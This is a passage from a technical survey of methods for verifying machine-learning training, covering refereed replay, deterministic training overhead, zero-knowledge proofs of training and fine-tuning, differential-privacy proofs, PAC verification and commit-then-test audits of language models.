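- An input: if it comes from the starting checkpoint, the honest trainer can prove this with a Merkle path. If it comes from an earlier node, the trainers have already agreed on that node's output, so the referee looks it up.
- An output: the referee repeats the operation on the agreed inputs.

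The referee does machine-learning computation only when the parties disagree about an output, and a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If that is still too much, the parties can divide the operation into smaller pieces. For example, they can split the largest matrix product in a language model's attention layer into matrix-vector products, each of which needs only dozens of megabytes of memory.

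### What the two methods require

| | Srivastava and colleagues | Arun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's arithmetic | 64-bit, rounded to 32-bit after each layer | 32-bit, in a fixed order |
| Extra records | Rounding log of 20 to 96 MB per step, plus hashes | Checkpoints and hashes |
| Reported slowdown in training | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 1.7 to 4.7 times |
| Second party | An auditor who repeats the run using the log | Another trainer who runs the same program |
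| Referee's work | Training between two checkpoints | At most one operation |
| Hardware tested | Three types of NVIDIA chip | Four NVIDIA cards |

Srivastava and colleagues' method has fewer software requirements, since the trainer can keep using the chip maker's routines within each layer. But the rounding works only if different chips give close enough results, and Arun and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. RepOps gives a firmer guarantee on chips that follow the same arithmetic standard, but it requires rewriting every operation the model uses.

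Verde's dispute protocol could replace RepOps with any other method that gives all parties identical results, such as requiring them all to use the same chips.

### Deterministic training on identical hardware

Exact replay takes much less extra time when the auditor and trainer use the same type of chip. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reported tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. They kept the usual fast routines but chose versions that always add numbers in the same order.

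| Tokens per training text | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the added time comes from the backward pass through the attention layers, which takes 23% to 82% longer in deterministic mode. Attention takes up a larger share of each step as the text gets longer, so training on very long texts would probably slow down by more than 8.2%.

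These tests used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each processor stores a slice of the weights and works on its own share of the batch. Making the communication between processors deterministic added almost no time. Tensor parallelism is harder to make deterministic because it splits individual matrix products across processors, which then add up their partial results in every layer. On the fast links inside one server, the standard method for this addition stopped being deterministic for messages above 128 MB. The deterministic alternatives reduced communication speed by 64% or 89%.

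It isn't clear how much this would slow a whole training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that even the faster alternative could add 6% to 10% to each step, but elsewhere they expect the effect to be small because the processors can communicate while they calculate. Their example is a 100 MB message, which is below the size at which the problem appears. They propose a custom routine that would be fast and deterministic, but they haven't built it or tested a full run.

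Exact comparison also makes hardware faults matter more. Processors occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. At those rates, a run the size of Llama 3.1's largest model, at around 10 million processor-hours, would have 100 to 1,000 errors. A single flipped bit could make an honest trainer lose a dispute, and a dishonest trainer could blame a deliberate change on faulty hardware. Nobody yet has a reliable test to tell a deliberate change from a hardware fault. Allowing small differences would hide many of these faults but would also make forgery easier again.

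### Use on live networks

Refereed delegation is already used outside machine learning. Arun and colleagues note that it underlies "optimistic rollups" such as Arbitrum and Optimism, which process blockchain transactions off the main chain and let others challenge the results.

Gensyn, the company where most of Verde's developers work, wants to do the same for machine learning. Its web page *Verde* describes the company's network as a free market in which anyone can offer computing power, and presents Verde as the way to check work done by untrusted machines. Gensyn says the network is a custom rollup on the Ethereum blockchain, linked to computation and verification that take place elsewhere.

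Gensyn's main network opened on 22 April 2026, according to *Gensyn's Vision*, a project page on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Its first application was Delphi, whose test version hosted a sports market with more than 87,000 traders. The page lists "auditable training" among the products to build in the third quarter of 2026, so the April launch isn't evidence that customers could already buy verified training. It also reports more than 230,000 model trainings on the earlier test network, but that figure doesn't show how many were checked or whether a referee ever caught a false result.

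Blog posts make stronger claims. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026) calls RL Swarm, Gensyn's reinforcement learning system, the first live test of verifiable decentralized training. The post also says that Verde finds disputed steps by binary search, although the published protocol compares many hashes per round. Another BlockEden.xyz post (2026) says that Gensyn's Judge system runs on RepOps and Verde, but Judge evaluates models rather than training them.

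The performance figures for RepOps come from its own developers. Their poster, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud et al., 2026), won a best poster award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May, but the award does not independently confirm the figures.

A referee program running on Ethereum can't simply repeat a disputed operation, because Ethereum's virtual machine has no native floating-point arithmetic. In 2025, Arun and colleagues left this part of the system for future work.

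## Zero-knowledge proofs of the training computation

Verifying a training run by replaying it requires a second party with enough hardware, and that party usually sees the training data and the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer proves that every operation in the run was correct, and the verifier checks the proof without repeating the training or seeing the data or the model. Generating the proof takes so much computation that the method has so far been limited to small models and single steps of larger ones.

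### The statement to prove

The definition by Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, treats training as a function:

model = C(data, rand)

C is the public training algorithm, including the architecture, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and rand is the random choices, such as the order of the data. The developer publishes a commitment to the data and randomness, a commitment to the finished model, and a proof that running the algorithm on the committed data and randomness produces the committed model. The algorithm, data and randomness determine a single correct model. Soundness means that a prover with realistic computing power has almost no chance of getting any other model accepted.

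A zero-knowledge proof of training is stricter than proof of learning, which was meant to rule out only forgeries that take less work than training. It also needs no tolerance for numerical error, because finite-field arithmetic is exact.

For a run of T steps, the prover claims to know a dataset D, a random seed R, and a series of weights W(t) and optimizer states S(t) that satisfy

B(t) = select(D, R, t)

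(W(t+1), S(t+1)) = update(W(t), S(t), B(t))

for every step t from 0 to T − 1. The dataset, the seed, the starting weights and the final weights must also match the published values or commitments.

A proof of inference covers one forward pass. For each training step, the prover must also show that:

1. the batch is the one that the declared rule selects from the committed dataset;
2. the backward pass calculates the gradient from the same weights and activations as the forward pass;
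3. the optimizer turns this gradient into the new weights and its own new state;
4. the step starts from the weights and optimizer state that the previous step produced.

The backward pass and the optimizer account for most of the extra computation. Of the other two conditions, the link between steps prevents a developer from presenting correct steps from several unrelated runs as a single run, and the check on batches prevents it from training on data that aren't in the committed dataset.

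In the one-weight model from the first section, the prover would show that the batch of 1 and 3 comes first, that its gradient at W = 0 is −2, and that the update gives 0 − 0.5 · (−2) = 1. The prover would then commit to the new weight, and the next step's proof would have to start from that commitment.

To check a shuffled dataset, the verifier can compare two products at a random value of X:

(X − a₁)(X − a₂)… = (X − b₁)(X − b₂)…

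Suppose the records are 2, 5 and 7, and the shuffled list is 7, 2 and 5. At X = 10, both products equal 120. If the prover replaces the 5 with a 6, the second product becomes 96. Garg and colleagues use a version that combines each record with its position, so it confirms a particular order as well as the contents.

### Logistic regression with simulated parties

Garg and colleagues start with logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. It is still used, for instance as a small classifier on the features that a large model extracts.

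Even here, the prover has to round after every fixed-point multiplication, and rounding is awkward to express in field arithmetic. Garg and colleagues handle this with MPC-in-the-head. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute on secret data while each holds only a share that reveals nothing by itself. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover simulates all the parties, in this case 512, runs the training among them and commits to everything each one sees. The verifier then picks some of the parties at random, and the prover opens their records. These contain too few shares to reveal the data, but a cheating prover would have to falsify some records without knowing which ones the verifier will pick.

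Rounding is easier among simulated parties. Suppose they share the secret number 1,234 and want to divide it by 100. They also share a random mask, say 5,678, and reveal only the sum, 6,912. Its last two digits are 12, and those of the mask are 78. The parties then calculate

(1,234 + 78 − 12) / 100 = 13

using their shares of 1,234 and 78. The exact answer is 12.34, and other masks would give 12. A real mask comes from a far larger range than the secret, so the sum reveals practically nothing.

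The prover supplies the masks, and the proof checks that they lie in the permitted range. This seems to let the prover choose whether a value rounds up or down, although each choice changes only the last digit.

Opening the full records would make the proof about as large as the computation. Garg and colleagues therefore use succinct proofs for the arithmetic each party does alone, and open only the parts of the records that the verifier needs for the remaining operations.

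Garg and colleagues tested their method on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, 4 GB in total. For one pass through the data, it took 518 seconds to prove the training and another 3,690 seconds to prove that the shares matched the committed data. Verification took about 27 seconds. They didn't implement a third part, which prepares the random masks before the data arrive, but they estimate that the whole proof would be under 350 MB.

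Ordinary training on the same data took about one second, so the two measured parts took about 4,200 times as long. Srivastava and colleagues quote 72 seconds for training and proof together on a dataset of this size, well below what Garg and colleagues report. The part of the proof that covers training also grows with the number of batches, so at 196 MB per pass, ten passes would need nearly 2 GB.

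### Proving layers and steps together

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) moved from logistic regression to neural networks with millions of weights. These networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the backward pass, ReLU lets the gradient through where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere.

zkDL proves both directions with the binary digits of the input z. In a four-digit format where the leading digit counts as −8, the number −3 is

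−3 = −8 + 4 + 0 + 1

The leading digit b is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for the rest. The prover then has to satisfy

a = (1 − b) · z

g_z = (1 − b) · g_a

where a is the output of ReLU, g_a is the gradient that arrives from the next layer, and g_z is the gradient that goes back to the previous one. For z = −3, both a and g_z are zero. The prover can't claim that b is 0, because the other digits stand for 4, 2 and 1 and never add up to a negative number. It must also show that every digit d is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when d(d − 1) = 0. Because the same b appears in both equations, the prover can't treat a unit as active in one direction and inactive in the other.

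The prover commits to these digits at every ReLU, which fixes the ReLU's input and output values. The prover can therefore prove one layer without first proving another. It can also prove training steps independently, because it commits to the weights before and after each step.

zkDL takes advantage of this by stacking operations of the same kind and similar size from many layers and steps. A stack of 8,192 matrix products becomes a single sum with one more index, and the sumcheck protocol handles that index in 13 extra rounds, since 2^13 = 8,192.

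Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on a network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 units each and about 10 million weights. It learned to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of 64, and the prover ran on one NVIDIA A100. These are the averages per training step:

| Steps proved together | Proving time | Commitments | Rest of the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, each operation in turn | 49 s | 750 kB | 85 kB | 46 s |
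| 1 | 6.2 s | 270 kB | 12 kB | 6.3 s |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 61 kB | 0.88 kB | 0.84 s |
| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.033 kB | 0.19 s |

At 0.86 seconds per step, proving one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 11 minutes. Proving time stops improving at 16 steps because the GPU runs out of memory and has to move data in and out. The prover must also keep every checkpoint in a group until it has made the proof.

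The verifier's work still grows with the length of the run. Checking 1,024 steps takes more than three minutes, though that is less than a quarter of the proving time. zkDL's main protocol also does not check that the batches follow a declared random order. A proof of the full statement would need to add such a check, for example the permutation check above.

### Proofs that check earlier proofs

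Recursive proofs keep the verifier's work constant however long the training run is. Checking a proof is a computation, so another proof can cover it. The proof for step 100 then establishes that step 100 was correct and that the prover had a valid proof for the first 99 steps, so the verifier reads only the latest proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that with separate proofs, the total size would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

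The prover must repeat a verifier's work inside every new proof, which can take a lot of computation. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) reduce this computation with a system called Kaizen, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They prove each gradient-descent step with a specialized form of GKR, the layer-by-layer method from the section on inference, and use polynomial commitments that the prover can combine as training continues. They report that Kaizen is 24 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs and has 27 times less memory overhead.

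Kaizen's main test trained VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, using a batch size of 16. Each iteration took 15 minutes to prove. The proof was 1.63 MB and took 130 milliseconds to verify, and neither figure depends on the number of iterations or the size of the dataset. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train.

Srivastava and colleagues point out that this was a simplified version of VGG-11, smaller than the original, and that the results cover one batch. Estimates for a whole run are therefore extrapolations. For 10,000 iterations, the proving time would be

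10,000 × 15 minutes = 150,000 minutes ≈ 104 days

Ten thousand training steps with batches of 16 would make 3.2 passes through CIFAR-10. Proving the 200 passes in Jia and colleagues' experiments would take nearly 18 years. The verifier would still need only 130 milliseconds, whereas 10,000 separate proofs of the same size would fill 16.3 GB and take 22 minutes to check.

At its reported speed, zkDL could prove 10,000 steps in about 2.4 hours, but checking them would take about 32 minutes. These times aren't directly comparable with those for VGG-11, whose convolutions use each weight many times per image, while zkDL's network uses each weight once. A single regulator with a graphics processor might still prefer zkDL's faster proving, but if thousands of customers each want to check the same run, a recursive proof that takes a fraction of a second to verify is much more useful.

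Abbaszadeh and colleagues later tested a tree-shaped form of recursion. The prover combines proofs of neighbouring stretches of training, much as a Merkle tree combines hashes, instead of extending one chain. This should make it easier to divide the work between machines, but the prover still has to prove every iteration.

### Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a large model by training a small set of added weights. It keeps an existing matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

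W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it has about 26 million entries. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they have about 82,000.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed VeriLoRA, proves a LoRA training step on a language model. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update to the added matrices B and A. It uses sumcheck for the matrix products and lookup tables for functions such as softmax and their gradients. B and A are attached to one attention weight matrix in each layer.

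Liao and colleagues tested VeriLoRA on six models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, using an A100 with 80 GB of memory and a single text per training step. Proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds, and verifying it took less than four seconds. Generating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave out this time when they give VeriLoRA's speed as about 250 seconds per step. For OPT-13B, the slowest model, proving the step and generating the commitments took more than 13 minutes in total.

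The following table compares the four systems. The tasks are too different for a ranking.

| | Garg and colleagues | zkDL | Kaizen | VeriLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | Fully connected network, 10 million weights | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million weights | OPT-13B with LoRA |
| Batch | 1,024 records | 64 images | 16 images | 1 text |
| Proving time | 70 minutes per pass of 256 steps | 0.86 s per step | 15 minutes per step | 249 s per step, plus 554 s for commitments |
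| Data for the verifier | Under 350 MB per pass | 8.7 kB per step | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 233 MB of commitments per step |
| Verification time | 27 s per pass | 0.19 s per step | 0.13 s for the whole run | 3.7 s per step |
| Hardware | One processor thread, 512 GB of memory | One A100 | – | One A100, 80 GB |

#### Why this is not a proof of pretraining

VeriLoRA's result is for a model with 13 billion parameters, nearly all of which stay frozen. Its prover needs weight gradients only for the small added matrices, although it still has to propagate gradients back through the frozen layers. Pretraining changes every weight at every step, so a prover for a model of the same size would need 13 billion weight gradients per step, plus optimizer updates and fresh commitments for all the weights.

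A pretraining batch is also far larger than one text. A batch of a million tokens contains about 490 texts of 2,048 tokens each. If VeriLoRA's texts were that long, proving a LoRA step on such a batch would take one A100 about 4.5 days. Proving all 260,000 steps of the run in the earlier example would take it about 3,200 years, and the proof would still cover only the small matrices.

A proof of fine-tuning does not show where the frozen weights came from. VeriLoRA produces a separate proof for each step, and each proof covers only the computation after the software has chosen the batch. To prove a whole fine-tuning run, a developer would also have to prove the batch choices and link the steps.

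### How large is the overhead at frontier scale?

The 500,000-fold overhead mentioned earlier is Baker and colleagues' estimate for frontier training runs. At that overhead, proving a run that costs $100 million, roughly the published estimates for Llama 3.1's largest model, would cost about $50 trillion if proving and training cost the same per unit of computation. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues also expect that the developer's architecture would not stay confidential.

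The overheads for small models are lower. Garg and colleagues' overhead was about 4,200, excluding the preparation phase. Sun and colleagues don't report an overhead for zkDL, but it can be roughly estimated from the size of the network. One step on 64 images takes about 6 × 10.5 million × 64 ≈ 4 billion operations. An A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the step takes at least 0.2 milliseconds, and zkDL's 0.86 seconds is up to about 4,000 times as long.

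These results don't refute the higher estimate. Developers train large models in 16-bit formats, for which the A100's peak speed is 16 times higher. Measured against that speed, zkDL's overhead could reach about 65,000. Its test also left out computationally demanding parts of frontier training, such as attention layers and communication between thousands of processors. The true figure could be well below 500,000, but even an overhead of 4,000 would make a complete proof of a $100 million run cost $400 billion.

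In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claimed that their design would reduce the overhead by roughly five orders of magnitude. This is misleading because it compares the overhead of a complete proof with the 2% to 10% that their sampling scheme would add during training, which excludes the proofs themselves. Their example of earlier work on training a whole network, rather than fine-tuning one, is still zkDL, with tens of millions of weights.

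### Proving that training followed a rule

Sometimes a verifier cares less about the resulting weights than about whether the developer followed a particular rule. Differential privacy is a good example. It limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible models, the training algorithm must satisfy

P(C(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(C(D′) ∈ O) + δ

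where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding a person's record makes no outcome more than about 10.5% more likely.

The usual method for training neural networks with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each step, the developer shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a limit c to length c, which restricts that example's influence. With c = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The developer then adds up the gradients and adds random noise to hide the remaining influence of each example.

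Testing the finished model can't establish that the developer trained it as claimed. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) demonstrates this using a backdoored training algorithm that, when triggered, outputs the training dataset instead of its normal result. An auditor who sees only ordinary outputs would have no reason to suspect the backdoor.

Confidential-DPproof, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the developer trained the model by DP-SGD. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), it protects against a developer who may cheat in any way, and it assumes that the auditor follows the protocol but may try to learn secrets from it.

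The proof has to cover the source of the noise as well as the arithmetic. A developer who chose the noise freely could pick values close to zero. If the auditor chose it, the auditor could subtract it and weaken the privacy guarantee. A common solution to this kind of problem is for the developer to commit to one random seed before the auditor sends another. Software then generates the noise from both seeds, so the developer can't control it and the auditor can't see it.

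Random numbers can also add to the computation needed to verify a private training method. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* compares two kinds of algorithm that achieve the best known privacy trade-offs. For a million records and 1,000 features, ignoring constant factors, one needs about a billion gradients and a billion random numbers. The other needs only about 20,000 random numbers but a trillion gradients. The paper's goal is to find methods whose privacy guarantees anyone could verify with less work than training takes.

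*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* stresses that even a perfect proof of DP-SGD depends on assumptions about the data. The developer chooses the dataset, and differential privacy protects single records. A developer who included one person's record 1,000 times could follow every step of the algorithm and still give that person much weaker protection than the certificate suggests. One remedy is for independent, trusted parties to supply the data. Individuals could also sign their own records, and the developer would prove that each record carries a valid signature.

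### What an accepted proof leaves open

Fixed-point training can still lose small updates, even at the finer scale that zkDL uses, where neighbouring numbers are about 0.000015 apart. Garg and colleagues also simplify the function that logistic regression uses to turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. A sum of 1 normally gives a probability of about 73%, but their version gives 100%. They cite earlier research in which such changes had little effect on accuracy.

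A developer could train the model it plans to sell in this arithmetic, so that the proof covers that model, but it would give up the fast floating-point units that make large runs affordable. Otherwise, it has to train twice, and the proof covers a model that differs slightly from the one it wants to sell.

Zero knowledge also makes bad data harder to notice. An auditor who replays the training sees the batches and might recognize a stolen book or a mislabelled image, whereas the verifier of a zero-knowledge proof sees only a commitment to the data. Garg and colleagues suggest adding proofs about the committed data, for example that it contains certain examples. This works only for defects that somebody can describe precisely in advance, which excludes many kinds of poisoning. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs of training to federated learning, where several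 parties train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, so no single party can inspect all of it.

The starting weights need separate evidence, as they do in a training log, although Garg and colleagues simplify this by making them public.

A proof that one training run was valid doesn't rule out other runs. The developer could train with 100 different seeds and prove only the run whose result it likes best. Garg and colleagues' protocol can prevent this by letting the verifier choose the randomness, provided the developer can't keep requesting new randomness. The developer could also prove that it trained one model on licensed text, then serve customers a different model trained on pirated text. A customer can guard against this by demanding a proof of inference that uses the same commitment to the weights as the training proof.

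Such a link does not help a regulator who wants to limit a developer's total training computation. A proof can account for every step of one run, but its commitments contain no information about runs the developer does elsewhere.

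## Proving what a trained model achieves instead of how it was trained

A developer can run the declared algorithm on the declared data, prove every step and still deliver a bad model, because the data may be unrepresentative or training may settle on poor weights. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to proofs of execution in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. They argue that a client who buys a classifier should be able to reject a poor one even if the company followed its instructions exactly.

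They therefore switch to the property claim from the first section, in which the verifier checks only whether the trained model is good enough, not which steps produced its weights.

### PAC verification

Goldwasser and colleagues build on a theory of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner receives labelled examples from an unknown source, such as patients' blood readings with their diagnoses. It must pick a rule h from a fixed class H, such as all rules that declare a patient ill above some cutoff. The loss L(h) is the probability that the rule mislabels a new example from the same source, and L(H) is the lowest loss that rules in the class can achieve. In PAC verification, the verifier wants a rule that satisfies

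L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

where ε is the permitted gap. An honest prover must be able to get such a rule accepted with probability at least 1 − δ. A dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, must have at most a probability δ of getting a worse rule accepted. The verifier can collect some labelled examples of its own, and the method is useful if it needs far fewer than it would take to learn a good rule from scratch.

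This is easy if some rule in the class makes no mistakes, because L(H) is then zero and the verifier only has to test h on fresh examples. About 15,000 examples are enough to estimate h's loss to within one percentage point with 90% confidence, however complicated the class is. By contrast, the number needed for learning grows with the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way.

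Usually no rule in the class is perfect, so a rule h that mislabels 15% of examples could be the best in the class or a very poor one. The verifier can measure h's error, L(h), but finding the lowest error in the class, L(H), seems to require searching the whole class, which amounts to learning. A prover that has already done the search can help.

#### A certificate that nothing much better exists

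Suppose the prover proposes a cutoff of 50 for the blood reading. It claims that 10% of all patients are ill with a reading below 50, and that another 10% are healthy with a reading of 50 or more. The proposed rule mislabels both groups, so its loss is 20%. Any lower cutoff still mislabels all of those healthy patients, and any higher cutoff still mislabels all of those ill patients, so no cutoff has a loss below 10%. The verifier only has to estimate the two percentages to confirm that the proposed loss is at most twice the best possible.

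Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of evidence a certificate of loss. They extend it to rules with d cutoffs, each for its own range of readings, and the prover supplies one certificate per cutoff. The verifier uses a statistical test to compare the whole pattern of errors with the prover's claims, instead of estimating each percentage separately. This takes about √d examples, while learning such a rule takes about d. For 10,000 cutoffs, that is 100 examples compared with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

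The result has a condition, which is that the verifier must settle for the weaker guarantee

L(h) ≤ 2 · L(H) + ε

The saving doesn't come from this concession, since learning to the same weaker standard still takes about d examples.

#### Cheaper data

Interaction can also let the verifier use data that is easier to collect. Some learning algorithms need to choose inputs and obtain their labels, as a laboratory does when it runs a new experiment. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol in which only the prover needs to do this, while the verifier uses random examples. It works for functions that combine a small number of simple patterns in a string of bits, a broad class that includes decision trees. Researchers believe that learning these functions from random examples alone is computationally hard.

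The verifier sends the prover a list of inputs to label and hides among them some whose labels it already knows. As a simplified example, if the prover mislabels 10% of the inputs and the verifier knows the labels of 30, the prover gets all 30 right with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. The actual protocol requires every possible input to be equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

#### Limits, and certificates without interaction

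Verification doesn't always take fewer examples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of functions for which it takes about as many. Mutreja and Shafer later proved that a verifier needs at least about √d examples when L(H) is unknown. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) discusses this result and adds protocols for further classes.

An interactive protocol also requires the developer to answer each verifier's questions. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, replace the interaction with a certificate that the developer publishes once. They consider algorithms that learn from averages over the data source. Gradient descent, for example, uses the average gradient at the current weights. Each average the algorithm needs depends on the earlier results, and estimating them all from the same data risks overfitting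 to accidents of the sample. To estimate k averages reliably from reused data, the algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √k.

The certificate lists the answers to all k questions, so a user can work out every question in advance and check all the answers against a single sample of their own data. The size of that sample grows only with log k. For a million questions, √k is 1,000, while the natural logarithm of k is about 14. If a hospital checks the certificate against its own patients' records and it passes, the model is as valid for those patients as one the hospital could have trained on those records with the same algorithm.

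This saves data but not computation, because the user has to retrace the whole algorithm, which takes roughly as long as running it. The main obstacle therefore remains for a client who lacks the hardware to train a large model. The method also works best for algorithms that make no random choices, and Ngo and Kim cover randomized ones only under further conditions.

### Weights near an optimum

For some models, the training data and the objective determine a single best set of weights. The prover can then show that its weights are close to the best ones without proving how it found them. Researchers proposed such a proof in 2025 and called it "optimum vicinity". In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) include closeness to an optimum among the properties that zero-knowledge proofs can certify.

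The idea requires the loss to be bowl-shaped (strongly convex), so that it has only one lowest point, W*. If the curvature of the bowl is at least μ in every direction, then

‖W − W*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(W)‖ / μ

The size of the gradient at the final weights thus limits how far those weights can be from the optimum. The prover commits to the weights and the data, then proves that the gradient over the whole dataset is small. This takes one gradient calculation, however many steps training took.

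The one-weight model from the first section shows how checking the result differs from checking the procedure. The best weight is 3.5, the average of the four training numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6. The curvature is 1, so the size of the gradient equals the distance from the best weight. The two short training runs ended at 3 and 2.25, where the gradients are −0.5 and −1.25. A verifier that accepts only weights within 0.1 of the best would reject both results, although both runs followed the rules. It would accept 3.5 from someone who calculated the average without training a model.

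Such a proof also limits the effect of undeclared data. If the developer secretly used extra examples, the final weights are still within the permitted distance of what the declared data alone would give. Choosing a favourable seed or batch order can't move them beyond that distance either. But the proof doesn't show that the developer used the declared data, because other datasets, such as two copies of 3.5, can have the same optimum.

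Linear and logistic regression meet the condition if the objective includes a suitable penalty for large weights. So does a classifier of this type trained on the outputs of a frozen neural network. Deep networks mostly don't meet it when all their layers are trained. Even the one-weight loss (W² − 1)² has a gradient of zero at −1, 0 and 1, but is lowest only at −1 and 1. A small gradient in a deep network therefore doesn't establish that the weights are near the best ones. There is also no single best set of weights, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights without changing the network's outputs.

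#### A substitute for deep networks

For deep networks, Tan and colleagues certify a measure that tends to go along with good performance on new data. Sharpness is the most that the training loss can rise when the weights move by a small distance ρ:

sharpness = max L(W + e) − L(W), over all changes e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

If a model has one weight and a quadratic loss, moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 when the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 when it is 100. In many experiments, models in flat regions of the loss have performed better on new data than models in sharp ones.

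A single sharpness measurement can miss a model that sits in a small flat region surrounded by steep slopes. Tan and colleagues therefore shift the weights several times in a row, using a small random batch to choose each direction, and measure the sharpness after each shift. They report that this "directional sharpness" exposed overfitted and backdoored models that looked normal by test accuracy and ordinary sharpness.

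A zero-knowledge proof of the sharpness score took 88.87 minutes for the image classifier VGG-11. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving all 150 epochs of its training step by step would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. But the two proofs establish very different things. A good sharpness score is statistical evidence of quality rather than a guarantee, and it depends on the training data. They assume that the verifier already has reason to trust the committed dataset, because a prover who could invent the data might also be able to fake a good score.

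### Commit first, then receive the test

A more direct way to judge a language model is to measure how well it predicts text that it hasn't seen. Both sides have a reason for caution. An auditor who publishes the test in advance gives the developer a chance to train on it, and a developer who reveals the weights risks losing them. *zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, describes a protocol to deal with both problems:

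1. The auditor chooses what to measure and the range of acceptable scores. Both parties fix the model's architecture.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them.
4. The developer runs the committed model on them and reports the score v.
5. The developer proves that the committed weights give this score, using the same kinds of proof as for inference.
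6. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and v is in the agreed range.

The usual score is the loss on the next token. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss is

−(ln 1/2 + ln 1/4 + ln 1/8) / 3 ≈ 1.39

A model that spread its guesses evenly over four tokens would have the same loss. The auditor could instead measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests, whether it does equally well on text from two groups of people, or whether it has an unusually low loss on a particular passage, which would suggest it memorized the passage. The auditor can also ask for proof that the model does better than an earlier committed version.

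The developer commits to the weights in step 2, so it can't adjust them to suit the test. But the auditor needs sequences the developer couldn't have predicted. If they come from a public benchmark, the developer may have trained on them before committing. The developer also sees the sequences during the audit, so the auditor can't safely use them again for the developer's next model.

#### What the reported times cover

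*zkLLMPoT* reports that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters. Verification takes less than half a second. These times are for a single sequence of 512 tokens, with the prover running on one A100 GPU and the verifier on a CPU.

These times are estimates based on benchmarks of individual operators, such as matrix products and softmax, not measurements of a full proof. The researchers timed each operator on synthetic data with the same dimensions as a real model's, then added up the times according to how often each model uses the operators. They estimated some times from tests at other sizes. A working system would also have to join these parts into a single proof, so its speed is still unknown.

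Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, it would take about half an hour for a model with 13 billion. The developer commits to the weights only once per model, but each audit also needs new commitments to the intermediate values.

A sequence of 512 tokens is a small test, too. If the losses on individual tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 2, their average would have a standard error of about 0.09. That is precise enough to detect the effect of specialized training in one example that *zkLLMPoT* cites, where the loss on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 10,000 tokens, or 20 such sequences. The auditor should also limit repeated attempts, because a developer who submits 20 substandard models, each with a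 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

#### What the auditor gains and gives up

The main advantage is that the amount of proving doesn't depend on the length of training. The proof covers one forward pass per test sequence and no gradients or optimizer updates, whereas Kaizen has to prove every training step. *zkLLMPoT* calls its method a proof of training and compares its proving times with Kaizen's, but the method is faster because it essentially proves inference and a final score instead of the training itself.

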